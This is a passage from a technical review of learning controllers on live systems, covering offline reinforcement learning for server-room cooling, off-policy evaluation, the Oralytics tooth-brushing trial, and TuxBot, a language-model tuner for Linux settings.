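The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without a recorded violation. If violations occur independently at a constant rate of r an hour, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours is e^(−2,000r), which is about 5% when r is 3/2,000. The true rate is therefore below one violation in 667 hours, or about 13 a year, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one a year would take three years without a violation.

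The policy controlled only some of the units for many of those hours. For the 79 hours of full control in the table, the same calculation rules out only rates above one violation every 26 hours. The PID controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25°C throughout their 14 days, so the record doesn't show which controller is safer. The calculation also doesn't cover conditions that never arose, such as a chiller failing during a heatwave.

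### Offline learning in simulated buildings

Wang and colleagues tested offline methods more widely, on a simulated building with flats and offices and a simulated data centre with two zones. They generated the logs themselves. Even ordinary learners eventually did well when the logs covered a wide range of actions. They did much worse when the logs came from a trained controller that added random noise to only 10% of its decisions, but the offline methods still worked.

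The best method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions that the logs don't support. A simpler method, which keeps the policy close to the logged actions and was the basis for the Tsinghua group's policy, did less well. But on the Tsinghua group's small installation, CQL saved energy by letting the cold aisle get too warm, so a method's rank in one building seems to be a poor predictor of its rank in another.

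Cutting the logs from a million records to 100,000 hardly affected performance. The simulated data centre makes six decisions an hour, so 100,000 records take about two years to collect, which many owners could manage. But the logs gave the best results when they contained a moderate amount of random variation, which ordinary controllers don't produce.

The results are also optimistic because Wang and colleagues ran every version of each policy in the simulator and reported the best one. An owner without a simulator has to choose a version without testing any of them first.

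### Estimating a policy's value from logs

Importance weighting estimates how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to records in which the old controller happened to act as the new policy would. For n recorded runs with total rewards R₁ to R_n, the estimate is

V = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = Π_t [π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The weight is the product of the ratios for every decision in the run.

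Suppose the old controller chose a fan speed of 80% nine times in ten and 70% otherwise, with rewards of 6.0 at 80% and 6.5 at 70%. The new policy would choose each speed half the time. If each run is a single decision, a record at 70% gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a record at 80% gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Over 100 records the estimate is (90 × 0.56 × 6.0 + 10 × 5 × 6.5)/100, or about 6.25, which is the new policy's true average reward.

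Longer runs cause trouble because the weights multiply. An hour has 12 decisions, and a run that used 70% for all of them would get a weight of 5¹², or about 244 million. Such a run would almost never occur in the logs, but if it did, it would dominate the estimate.

If the old controller always chose 80%, the method fails. No record shows what happens at 70%, and calculating the weight for that speed requires dividing by zero. The records at 80% get a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is 3.0 instead of 6.25, and a million more records would give the same answer. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that the formula underestimates a new policy when the two policies don't use the same actions. *DOLCE* (2025) explains that the data contain no information about rewards in these unsupported regions.

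Logs often come from deterministic systems. PID controllers follow a fixed formula, and *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes the same problem in online advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats fully deterministic logs as a harder case than logs that merely lack some actions. Zhan and colleagues used offline evaluation tests to choose which policies to deploy, but with logs from PID controllers, they could not have learned much from importance weighting alone.

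An owner can avoid the problem by adding some randomness to the controls before learning begins. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing all actions equally often is the best way to collect data when nothing is known about the new policy or the rewards, but warns that this makes the system take undesirable actions. A cautious owner could instead randomly shift fan speeds by a few percentage points in a small share of decisions and record the probability of each choice. The logs would then provide evidence about small changes to the policy but none about large ones.

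### Deploying only a proven improvement

Safe policy improvement sets a standard that a new policy has to meet before it replaces the old one. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) writes it as

Pr(V_new ≥ V_old − ζ) > 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss the owner will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of error. One way to apply it is to calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement and, as in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), adopt the new policy only if that bound is above zero.

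OnlineTune checked each database setting against a similar bound, but here the bound covers a whole policy and is computed from logs alone. If the bound isn't above zero, the old controller stays in use.

The data for this test must be separate from the data used to find the policy. If 20 policies are no better than the baseline and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the logs to find one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, their algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

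*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another method, which applies the caution to each action separately. The new policy can depart from the baseline only where the logs contain enough examples. With a minimum of 50 records, the policy in the fan example could move from 80% to 70%, but not to 50%. If the old controller had always chosen 80%, the method would change nothing. OnlineTune could avoid this limit because it enlarged its safe set through live trials, which an offline learner can't run.

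### Shadow running

Engineers can run a policy in shadow mode, as Ali and colleagues did with their hotel controller, to find missing readings, wrong units, late outputs and nonsensical commands while the old controller stays in charge. Zhan and colleagues did a similar check, which they call open-loop inspection, before putting their policy in control.

Shadow running can't show the consequences of the policy's actions. If the policy keeps recommending 70% while the fans run at 80%, the aisle never warms up, and nobody learns what the policy would do in a warmer aisle. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a worst-case result for the related problem of learning to imitate correct decisions. If the policy errs in 1% of the situations in its training data, the bound on its mistakes over 100 live decisions is of the order of 100² × 0.01 = 100, so every decision could be wrong. The bound is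 this high because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the policy makes more mistakes. If the policy could also train on the states it reaches itself, the bound would be of the order of one.

Letting the policy control only four units at first covers part of this gap, because the policy then has to deal with the effects of its own actions. The other units remain under PID control and can compensate for some of its mistakes, but this also means a successful trial is only partial evidence that the policy could control every unit in the room.

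### A gate that can refuse

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test that approves a trained policy, rejects it or abstains. If the test abstains, a conventional controller stays in charge. Before the test, the owner specifies the conditions that the policy must handle, such as noisy sensors and delayed commands, and the largest share of those conditions in which it may fail. That limit was 5% in the experiments.

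The gate searches a simulator for conditions in which the policy is close to failing. A neural network predicts the policy's failure rate from the results. The gate then adds a safety margin, calculated from the network's past errors on about 500 other policies. If the margin is 2 percentage points, the gate approves a policy with a predicted failure rate of 2%, because the total of 4% is within the limit. It abstains if the predicted rate is 4% and rejects the policy if the predicted rate is 7%.

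Jang and colleagues tested the gate on a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the policies it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, and it gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies. The formal guarantee is looser and allows up to 10% of all submitted policies to be both unsafe and approved. If the gate approved 20 out of 100 policies, half of those 20 could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold.

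The guarantee also applies only to the simulator and the conditions the owner specified. False approvals rose to 7.2% when actual conditions differed from these by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend validating the simulator against the real plant and running the policy in shadow mode. Calibration also takes 250,000 simulated runs if each of the 500 policies faces 500 conditions, the number they consider enough. The Tsinghua group could not have used this gate for its server rooms because it lacked an accurate simulator, which is why it had turned to logs.

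## Brushing prompts in a dental clinical trial

The researchers who built Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, started with no records of prompts being sent, whereas the logs from the Chinese server rooms included some changes in fan speed. In a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024, the app's learner decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or a chance to win a gift for a charity. The participants were patients of dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), all at risk of dental disease. Each took part for 70 days, using an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing.

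### Simulating people who have never had a prompt

No model of how people respond to prompts is as good as the physical models of a cooling tower. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, point out that the response depends on mood, stress and who else is present, none of which the app observes. Their only brushing data came from an earlier study, ROBAS 2, which tracked 32 people for 28 days and sent them no messages.

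The team built a test bed from these data. A single model for all 32 people made the simulated people too alike, so the team fitted a separate model to each person. These models simulated how each person would brush without prompts. To add the effect of a prompt, the team asked experts in dental and behavioural health what sizes were plausible, and assumed that the effect would be no larger than that of ordinary influences such as the time of day. The test bed had eight versions, and in some of them prompts worked better for some people than for others.

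The test bed couldn't show whether prompts work, and a policy trained on it would mostly have learned the experts' guesses. The team used the test bed only to compare learning methods, looking for one that did well in all eight versions. This is a reasonable use of an inaccurate simulation, because a method that misses an effect deliberately built into it will probably miss a real one too.

The choice of method was hard to reverse, the kind of design decision Trella and colleagues call a "one-way door". The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. The registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), appeared ten months before the main trial began. If the team had improvised changes to the learner halfway through, other scientists couldn't have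 repeated the trial or told which version produced the results. The team ran a pilot with ten participants in spring 2023, before the design was final.

### Acting before there are data

The learner used a form of Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which effects are plausible before the trial. Each result then shifts and narrows the distribution. The basic method draws a random value for the prompt's benefit from the current distribution and sends the prompt if the value is positive.

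Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Zero is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations below the estimate. About 73% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the learner sends a prompt about 73% of the time. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 while the estimate stays at 0.3, zero is three standard deviations below the estimate and the learner sends a prompt 99.9% of the time. Exploration therefore declines automatically as evidence accumulates.

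*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main trial's prior, which apparently came from the pilot. The prior expresses a prompt's benefit in seconds of brushing. For a participant in the morning, with middling figures for recent brushing and prompts, who hadn't opened the app the day before, the prior benefit was 0 seconds with a standard deviation of 17, so a prompt was as likely to help as not. If they had opened it, the prior added 53 seconds, with a standard deviation of 56. The combined standard deviation is √(17² + 56²), or about 59, so the probability that a prompt helps was about 82%. From its first day, the learner could therefore favour people who had opened the app the day before.

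An extra 53 seconds is a very large effect when dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and ten people are too few to support it well. The prior's large standard deviation reduces the harm from a poor estimate, because new data can quickly outweigh the prior.

### From an estimate to a sending probability

Basic Thompson sampling causes two problems in a trial. Where prompts make almost no difference, repeating the trial could produce a very different policy, because chance can push the probability of sending a prompt towards 0 or 1. Where the benefit is clear, the learner almost always sends a prompt, which leaves little data on what happens without one. The server-room logs had the same gap wherever the old controller always chose the same fan speed.

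*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, by Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), gives the function that the trial used instead:

ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c·e^(−bx)]^k

Here x is a possible value of the benefit, L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest sending probabilities, and b, c and k set the shape of the curve between them. Basic Thompson sampling counts every positive value of x as 1 and every other value as 0. The function ρ rises gradually, so slightly positive and slightly negative values count almost the same. The learner averages ρ over its distribution for x and sends a prompt with the resulting probability.

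The table uses the limits the team planned in 2022, 0.35 and 0.75. For illustration, b is 5, and c and k are both 1.

| Estimated benefit | Basic Thompson sampling | With smoothing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ± 0.5 | 73% | 63% |
| 0.3 ± 0.1 | 99.9% | 67% |
| −0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.1% | 43% |

With these limits, each decision has at least a 25% chance of resulting in a prompt and at least a 25% chance of resulting in none. In the importance weighting described for the server rooms, no decision could then get a weight above 1/0.25 = 4, so analysts could use the records to evaluate other policies. However, the limits also make the treatment worse for some participants. Somebody would still receive about 49 prompts in 140 decisions even if the evidence showed that prompts were useless for them, and somebody whom prompts clearly helped would miss at least 35.

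### 140 decisions per person

Each participant provided only 140 decisions, two a day for 70 days. The team considered this too few to learn how a prompt today changes a person's response next week, so it treated the task as a contextual bandit. Prompts still have delayed effects, because people tire of them. The reward was therefore brushing time in seconds minus a penalty for prompting somebody who had recently received many prompts, with an extra penalty if that person was already brushing well.

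The state consisted of the time of day, brushing and prompts over the past week, and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. The designers had also wanted to use the morning's brushing for the evening decision, but that data arrived only after the participant opened the app, and many people wouldn't do that in time.

All participants shared one model, an arrangement known as full pooling. The prior's noise figure shows why. A person's brushing time varied from session to session with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If half of one person's 140 decisions led to a prompt, the standard error of the estimated benefit at the end of the trial would be

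62 × √(1/70 + 1/70) ≈ 10.5 seconds.

An estimate from one person's data is too imprecise to distinguish a benefit of 10 seconds from none. Pooling data from 72 people reduces the standard error to about 1.2 seconds, but the model then treats two people in the same state identically, even if prompts help one and irritate the other.

After the trial, Trella and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's data and used these models to simulate the trial. They ran 500 simulations in which the controller shared one model across participants and 500 in which it used a separate model for each. Average brushing time, counting missed sessions as zero, was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate ones. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the difference is negligible, and it was undetectable for the quarter of participants who brushed least. The simulation also assumed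 that a prompt could never make anyone brush less. If prompts do have that effect on some people, separate models would have an advantage that this test couldn't show.

The learner updated its model once a week, on Sunday mornings. According to the 2022 design, a phone could receive a new policy only when its owner opened the app, so faster updates would often have gone unused. With weekly updates, there were only about ten versions of the policy during each participant's time in the trial, and new evidence could take seven days to affect anyone.

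### A schedule for the next 70 days

Every morning, the software drew up a schedule of prompts for each participant covering the next 70 days. The schedule downloaded the next time the participant opened the app. If the connection or the learning algorithm failed, the phone could keep following the last schedule it had downloaded.

Decisions for later days in a schedule used weaker information. For the first day, the learner used the participant's current state. For the rest of the first two weeks, it reused the latest brushing average and assumed that the participant had not opened the app the day before, which was sensible because a participant who had opened it would have received a newer schedule. After two weeks, the software sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. As a result, decisions were least personalized for people who ignored the app, who perhaps needed the most help.

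The schedule was one of three fallbacks that the team specified in advance. The load balancer's fallback took over when a queue grew dangerously long, whereas these responded to software faults:

- If a new schedule didn't reach the phone, the app followed the last one it had received.
- If the learner couldn't construct a schedule, the software chose each prompt with a probability of 50%.
- If data were missing or malformed, the software stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

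The trial needed all three:

| Fault | Dates | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's service went down | 16–17 November, 24–25 January | 23, then 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| Learner couldn't read its own database | 30 October, 17 November, 21 February | 1, 1 and 5 | 50% probability |
| No usable data on app use | 25–30 November, 15–16 December | One each time | Left out of the update |

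These faults affected 109 participant-days, about 2% of the total, and the two outages of the learner's service accounted for 94 of them. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, trace one of the data faults to growth in the trial. As more people joined, the learner sent data requests faster than the central software would accept them, and the software began ignoring requests. When the paper was written, the team was still investigating why the learner had lost contact with its database.

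### Protecting participants and keeping the data usable

Trella and colleagues require a learner in a clinical trial to protect the participants and to leave data that scientists can use afterwards. Too many prompts can burden participants until they ignore the prompts or drop out, while too few deprive them of the treatment. For the data to be usable, the software must save every state, action and reward, the probability of each action when it was chosen, the random seeds and the code version.

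The monitoring system sorted faults by their effect on the trial. A red fault harms participants or ruins data, and needs attention at once. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or personalising, which is less urgent because a fallback is in place. A green fault only needs documenting, so that analysts can allow for it.

The automatic checks detected the faults in the table and emailed the engineers. Staff found another fault early in the trial, when they noticed on a dashboard that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The central software hadn't waited long enough for the learner's response and had sent blank schedules to some phones. The fallbacks didn't help, presumably because the app accepted a blank schedule as valid. Engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

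*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, by Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), reports that the team had little time to build the Oralytics system. Its checks were broad, so engineers spent longer finding the cause of each alert, and staff had to check by hand whether anyone was getting too many prompts. The system for a later trial, MiWaves, which aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults, had more specific checks but still had a fault on its first day. Staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the learning algorithm, and one person received the decision meant for another.

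Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a sending probability outside its limits. But Oralytics enrolled 79 people and had only 72 left for the analysis, because a fault in saving the data made seven people's records unusable. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later excluded ten people, possibly including some of those seven, because synchronisation problems had caused prompts to be delivered outside their 70 days. Both faults would count as red under the framework's definitions, so the monitoring system's record is weaker than its list of caught faults suggests.

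### Whether the learner learned

In some situations, the learner's estimate of a prompt's benefit rose steadily during the trial. Random choices can produce such a trend even if prompts do nothing. To test for this, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, using simulated people for whom prompts made no difference in that situation. They then compared the simulated estimates with the real ones.

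They highlight three results. The evidence that prompts help looked real for evening decisions about people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. The evidence against sending a prompt looked real for morning decisions about people who were already brushing well, had received several prompts and had opened the app. This doesn't mean that prompts made these people brush less, because the estimate is for the reward, which includes the penalty for too many prompts. On mornings after poor brushing and several prompts, the estimate had also risen, but the simulations without any effect looked the same.

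This is moderate evidence that the learner found a real pattern. The researchers judged it from plots and report no correction for examining 16 situations, some of which could stand out by luck. It isn't evidence that the learner improved anyone's brushing, because every participant had the same learner and there was no comparator. Deciding at random twice a day whether to send a prompt might have worked as well. Because each of the learner's decisions was partly random, analysts can estimate a prompt's effect on the next brushing session, which the team planned as the trial's main analysis.

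### Prompts that arrived too late

The most common failure was sending a prompt after the participant had already brushed. No software check could have caught this, because everything worked as designed. The app timed its prompts by the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start, though published accounts differ on whether it sent them at those times or up to an hour earlier. Gullapalli and colleagues looked at the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session and found that 47.6% of the prompts came after the brushing. These roughly 860 wasted prompts were a quarter of all those sent. The learner counted them as prompts it had tried, which made prompts in general look less effective than they were.

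The second trial applies learning to the timing of prompts. The team had planned to start it in spring 2025. DecenTrialz's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the dates as January 2026 to September 2027. Some participants probably joined a little earlier, since 20 had finished by 20 April 2026 and the full programme lasts 19 weeks. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the trial will include 230 adults from three sets of clinics in California, with half the participants in a control group without digital coaching. The main outcome is how well participants keep to the recommended frequency and duration of brushing, and results are not yet available.

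The learner no longer decides whether to send a prompt. The software sends each one with a fixed probability of 50%, which gives an average of one a day. A separate model for each person predicts when they will brush, starting from a prior based on the first trial, and schedules the prompt at

predicted time − α × standard deviation,

where α sets the degree of caution. If α is 1 and the model predicts 8:00 with a standard deviation of an hour, the prompt is due at 7:00. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 20 minutes, it is due at 7:40.

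Among the first 20 people to finish the second trial, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had given. Sending every prompt an hour before the stated time might achieve part of this gain. In the first trial's data, that rule gained 4 percentage points on the same measure, while the model gained about 10. The early results from the second trial don't include the rule.

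They may also make the model look better than it is, because a prompt can lead somebody to brush soon afterwards. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) tested the timing method on data from 68 of the first trial's participants, and avoided this problem by using only brushing sessions with no prompt before them. The second trial could do the same, since about half of its decisions lead to no prompt.

Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend this approach, in which each trial supplies the priors and the test bed for the next. The first trial's data were clearly better than the ROBAS 2 data because they included prompts, but two of the three simulations used to prepare the new timing method still relied on an assumed effect of prompts on brushing times.

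### Consent to exploration

To explore, the algorithm sent some prompts that would probably do nothing and withheld some that would probably help. An unnecessary notification does little harm, so the minimum sending probability is easy to justify. It would be indefensible to set a minimum probability of giving someone an unsuitable drug, and Trella and colleagues note that trials with such risks restrict the available actions according to the participant's condition.

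UCLA's institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people, approved the protocol and the consent procedures. The published entry criteria required participants to agree to have their brushing data collected automatically for ten weeks. To consent to exploration, people should also know that a program will choose their treatment partly at random, that it will sometimes act against its best estimate to gather data, and that their results will affect what other participants receive. With a shared model, those who join first contribute the most to others and gain the least, because the learner relies almost entirely on its prior when it chooses their treatment.

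A review board approves a trial before it starts, but this learner's policy changed every week, so the board could examine only the limits on later policies: the list of possible actions, the lowest and highest probabilities, the number of prompts that should trigger an alarm, and the fallbacks. Fixing these limits in advance protects participants and makes the trial repeatable.

The choice of participants also matters because their data become the next trial's prior. The team designed Oralytics for marginalised people at risk of dental disease, but the first trial required a smartphone and home Wi-Fi. It also excluded people whose living situations were too erratic for regular data collection, so the data do not include them. Gullapalli and colleagues show that the learned schedule did worse than self-reported brushing times for one participant who brushed at highly irregular times.

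## Linux hosts tuned by a language model

TuxBot, a program that adjusts a Linux server's settings while the server runs, takes its starting assumptions from a language model, whereas the Oralytics learner took them from a pilot with ten patients. The model learned about Linux from ordinary text and has had no training on that server. *SemaTune* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026), whose title is another name for the program, presents it as a remedy for tuners that treat settings as numbers without meaning.

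### Settings that are valid one at a time

Linux has more than 1,200 settings. Some control how long a program runs before another gets a turn, how deeply an idle processor core sleeps, or how the server collects packets from the network. The only information most tuners have about each setting is its permitted range.

Liargkovas and colleagues used the tuner MLOS to adjust eight settings on a server running Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. The server received 500,000 requests a second. MLOS used Bayesian optimisation to reduce the 99th-percentile delay, which only one request in 100 exceeds.

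| Time (seconds) | 99th-percentile delay (ms) | Requests answered per second | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 499,995 | Sensible |
| 20 | 64.2 | 458,990 | Extreme busy polling, light sleep only |
| 25 | 68.4 | 466,478 | Extreme busy polling, 50 ms turns |
| 150 | 1.8 | 499,390 | Sensible again |
| 225 | 15.0 | 498,136 | Minimum processor speed 70%, maximum 10% |
| 250 | 54.4 | 425,471 | Minimum 63%, maximum 3%, heavy busy polling |

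With busy polling, a core keeps checking for new packets instead of waiting for a signal that one has arrived. This saves a little time on each packet but keeps the core occupied. Letting programs run for longer turns reduces the time lost switching between them. Either setting might suit some servers, but together they can leave a request that needs a millisecond of work waiting 50 milliseconds for its turn.

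At 225 seconds, MLOS set the minimum processor speed above the maximum. Delay increased tenfold, but the server still answered 99.6% of the requests, so an operator watching only that percentage would have missed the slowdown.

Liargkovas and colleagues argue that writing constraints by hand can't solve the problem, because there are too many interactions and the bad ones depend on the hardware and workload. Their argument is convincing for busy polling, but a rule against setting a minimum above a maximum takes only one line of code, and similar rules from experts helped protect the databases that OnlineTune tuned.

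### A queue that outlasts its cause

On Memcached, the delay returned to normal at 150 seconds, once MLOS had changed the settings. On the search engine Xapian, the delay stayed extremely long for the rest of the session. Liargkovas and colleagues call the Xapian result a metastable failure, in which a system remains in a bad state after the cause has gone.

The best-known kind is a retry storm, like the one on the server whose users reloaded slow pages. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. After a large enough surge, retries keep the backlog growing even after new requests return to 30 per step. They found that handling original requests before retries can prevent this. Once such a failure starts, operators often have to restart the system.

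Metastable failures are common in large services. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 of them at 11 organisations, and attributes at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to such failures.

With the default settings, Xapian's 99th-percentile delay was about 50 milliseconds. With MLOS it was about 25 seconds during tuning and 81 seconds afterwards. The delay would have fallen if the queue had only been draining. Either the backlog was sustaining itself or MLOS, which went on changing settings, kept choosing bad ones. It is impossible to tell which from figures for whole phases.

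A long queue left by one trial also distorts the tuner's measurements in the next, although ordinary Bayesian optimisation, like SafeOpt, assumes that trials have no such effect. If MLOS had returned to the default settings with thousands of requests waiting, it would have measured a delay of many seconds and recorded the defaults as terrible.

### What the language model works from

TuxBot's prompt has a fixed part and a part that changes at every step. The fixed part contains the goal, such as minimising delay while keeping processor power below 60 watts. It also lists every setting with a description, type and range, and includes advice to explore first and then refine. The changing part contains the current settings, the latest measurements and a record of recent changes with their results. In the paper's example, the record shows a delay of 15.1 milliseconds with one limit on core sleep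 and 11.4 with another.

Two language models tune the host. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answers in one to three seconds and can propose a change after every five-second measurement. Gemini 2.5 Flash takes 8 to 16 seconds and revises the overall strategy every few tens of seconds, while the faster model keeps proposing changes. When the slower model finishes, its conclusions replace the faster model's accumulated notes, which keeps the prompt short.

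TuxBot also keeps a record of every session. At the start of a new one, it measures the server for one interval, finds the three past sessions with the most similar measurements, and has the slow model summarise them. The summary might include a warning that turns shorter than 100 microseconds were unstable. New measurements can override the summary. TuxBot therefore learns from the site by storing lessons as text, without changing the model.

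### A typed check instead of a command line

The model can't change Linux settings directly. It returns settings and values in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks each one. The setting must be on the session's list, its value must have the right type and be within the permitted range, and certain known dependencies between settings must hold. If Linux rejects a change, the previous settings stay in effect.

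Liargkovas and colleagues also gave an agent a terminal while the server ran TPC-C, the order-processing benchmark. The agent turned off processor cores and changed the disk scheduler, the system's tuning profile and how Linux buffers disk writes. An agent with a command line can do anything its account permits, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that coding agents by then ran with all of the developer's privileges.

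The typed check limits which settings the model can change, but many harmful values are within the allowed ranges. All the tuners in the evaluation, including MLOS, used the same check. If it was also active in the Memcached example, it allowed a minimum speed of 70% with a maximum of 10%. TuxBot therefore depends on the model to avoid most bad combinations.

### Thirteen benchmarks

All 13 workloads were benchmarks with no real users, although Liargkovas and colleagues describe them as live. The benchmarks included databases, web search, speech recognition and large-scale data processing. Four came from TailBench, a suite that generates its own requests. Each benchmark ran alone on a research server with 40 hardware threads. The tuners had 30 five-second intervals to adjust eight settings, and TuxBot then kept its final choice for another 20 intervals. The researchers repeated each test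 five times.

TuxBot finished 72.5% better than Ubuntu's default settings on average. For delays, the paper calculates improvement by dividing the default's delay by the tuner's and subtracting one, so 72.5% better means a 42% shorter delay. MLOS finished 32% worse than the defaults, and the other three conventional tuners (a simpler Bayesian optimiser and two reinforcement learners) did worse still. A TuxBot session cost about $0.20 in model fees. Running sessions back to back would cost roughly $100 a day per server, which is one reason to stop once the settings are good.

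The table shows the final 99th-percentile delay in milliseconds for seven of the workloads:

| Workload | Defaults | TuxBot | MLOS | Simpler Bayesian optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masstree (data store) | 23.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Silo (in-memory database) | 22.6 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Xapian (search) | 49.1 | 38.6 | 80,621 | 70,549 |
| Memcached | 1.4 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| TPC-C | 77.7 | 66.1 | 80.9 | 95.6 |
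| Wikipedia (database queries) | 41.7 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| YCSB (data store) | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Masstree and Silo account for most of the average gain. Every tuner improved both of them greatly, so the defaults evidently suited them badly. Without these two, TuxBot's average improvement is about 10%, which is also its result on the median workload.

TuxBot's lead over MLOS depends just as much on two other workloads, Xapian and Memcached. The paper reports a lead of 153%, which falls to 24% without them. With all four workloads removed, the lead on the remaining nine is about 9%. On the Wikipedia benchmark, TuxBot ended with the longest delay of any tuner.

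On Memcached, TuxBot avoided MLOS's failure but finished no better than the defaults. During tuning, it lengthened Memcached's delay by about 18% and slowed speech recognition by 11%. Excluding Xapian and Memcached, TuxBot did worse than the defaults in 17% of tuning intervals, or about five out of 30, compared with 29% for MLOS.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to MLOS, which continued to experiment in the final 20 intervals. An owner would normally have stopped it and kept the best settings it had found. Unlike OnlineTune, none of the comparators was designed to be safe on a live system. The results are good evidence that a language model can avoid disasters that a tuner without safeguards runs into, but they don't show that it is safer than a tuner with a confidence test and a few expert rules.

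Liargkovas and colleagues intend TuxBot for long-running services with steady demand. It isn't suited to short jobs, rapidly changing loads or overloads that need a response within a second. It tunes for one main application per server, and has to start a new session if conditions change a lot.

### When the real measurement is missing

Many applications don't report their delays to the operating system, so a tuner has to use a substitute measure. One candidate is instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions a processor completes in each tick of its clock. But a core that is polling can complete many instructions while requests wait, so a high IPC doesn't always mean short delays.

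On the Wikipedia benchmark, MLOS produced twice the delay when it optimised IPC or cache misses (failures to find data in the processor's fast memory) as when it optimised delay directly. *An Expert in Residence*, a 2025 workshop paper from the same group, had found that optimising substitutes such as IPC still kept delays low in its set-up. A substitute that works for one workload can evidently give poor results on another.

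TuxBot can give the model many measurements at once, such as processor load, power use and time spent in each sleep state. With only these, it improved on the defaults by an average of 31.9%, compared with 72.5% when it had the application's own performance. The paper's abstract says TuxBot in this restricted setup beat MLOS, which was given the application's performance, by 93.7 percentage points. That figure comes from a ratio (1.319/0.681 = 1.937), and the difference is about 64 points.

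The average improvement rises from 31.9% to 64.0% when Xapian and Memcached are excluded. For these two workloads to lower the average that much, their delays must have averaged about 2.5 times the default. MLOS did far worse on the same two workloads, but an owner with no application measurements would still have no direct way to notice the harm.

### Which parts of TuxBot matter

The main benefit of having two loops is lower cost. Excluding Xapian and Memcached, using the slow model for every decision gave a final improvement of 89.7%, close to the 87.2% from using both models, but it cost $0.42 a session instead of $0.20. The fast model alone cost $0.12 but achieved only 25.4%.

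In another version, the language model spent ten intervals narrowing the ranges, and MLOS then searched within them. Across all 13 workloads, this version finished 26% worse than the defaults, and Xapian's delay reached 46 seconds. The narrower ranges evidently still contained damaging combinations.

Liargkovas and colleagues tested three workloads (TPC-C, Silo and a Sysbench database test) with up to 41 settings. Going from 8 settings to 41 reduced MLOS's final improvement from 76% to 13% and TuxBot's from 217% to 156%. With 41 settings, the version of TuxBot that handed over to MLOS had the highest final improvement, 204%, but it gained much less during tuning than TuxBot alone.

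Memory of earlier sessions raised TuxBot's final improvement on the same three workloads from 145% to 203%. Retrieving only the most similar session gave a worse result than no memory. The stored sessions excluded these three workloads but included Masstree, which comes from the same suite as Silo and improved by a similar factor. This made the experiment a fairly easy test of transfer.

The final improvement also depended on the model. It was 217% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 153% with the newer Gemini 3 Flash, and 144% with Kimi K2, which cost about $0.05 a session. Results varied much more between runs with Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 than with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

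### Second-hand knowledge

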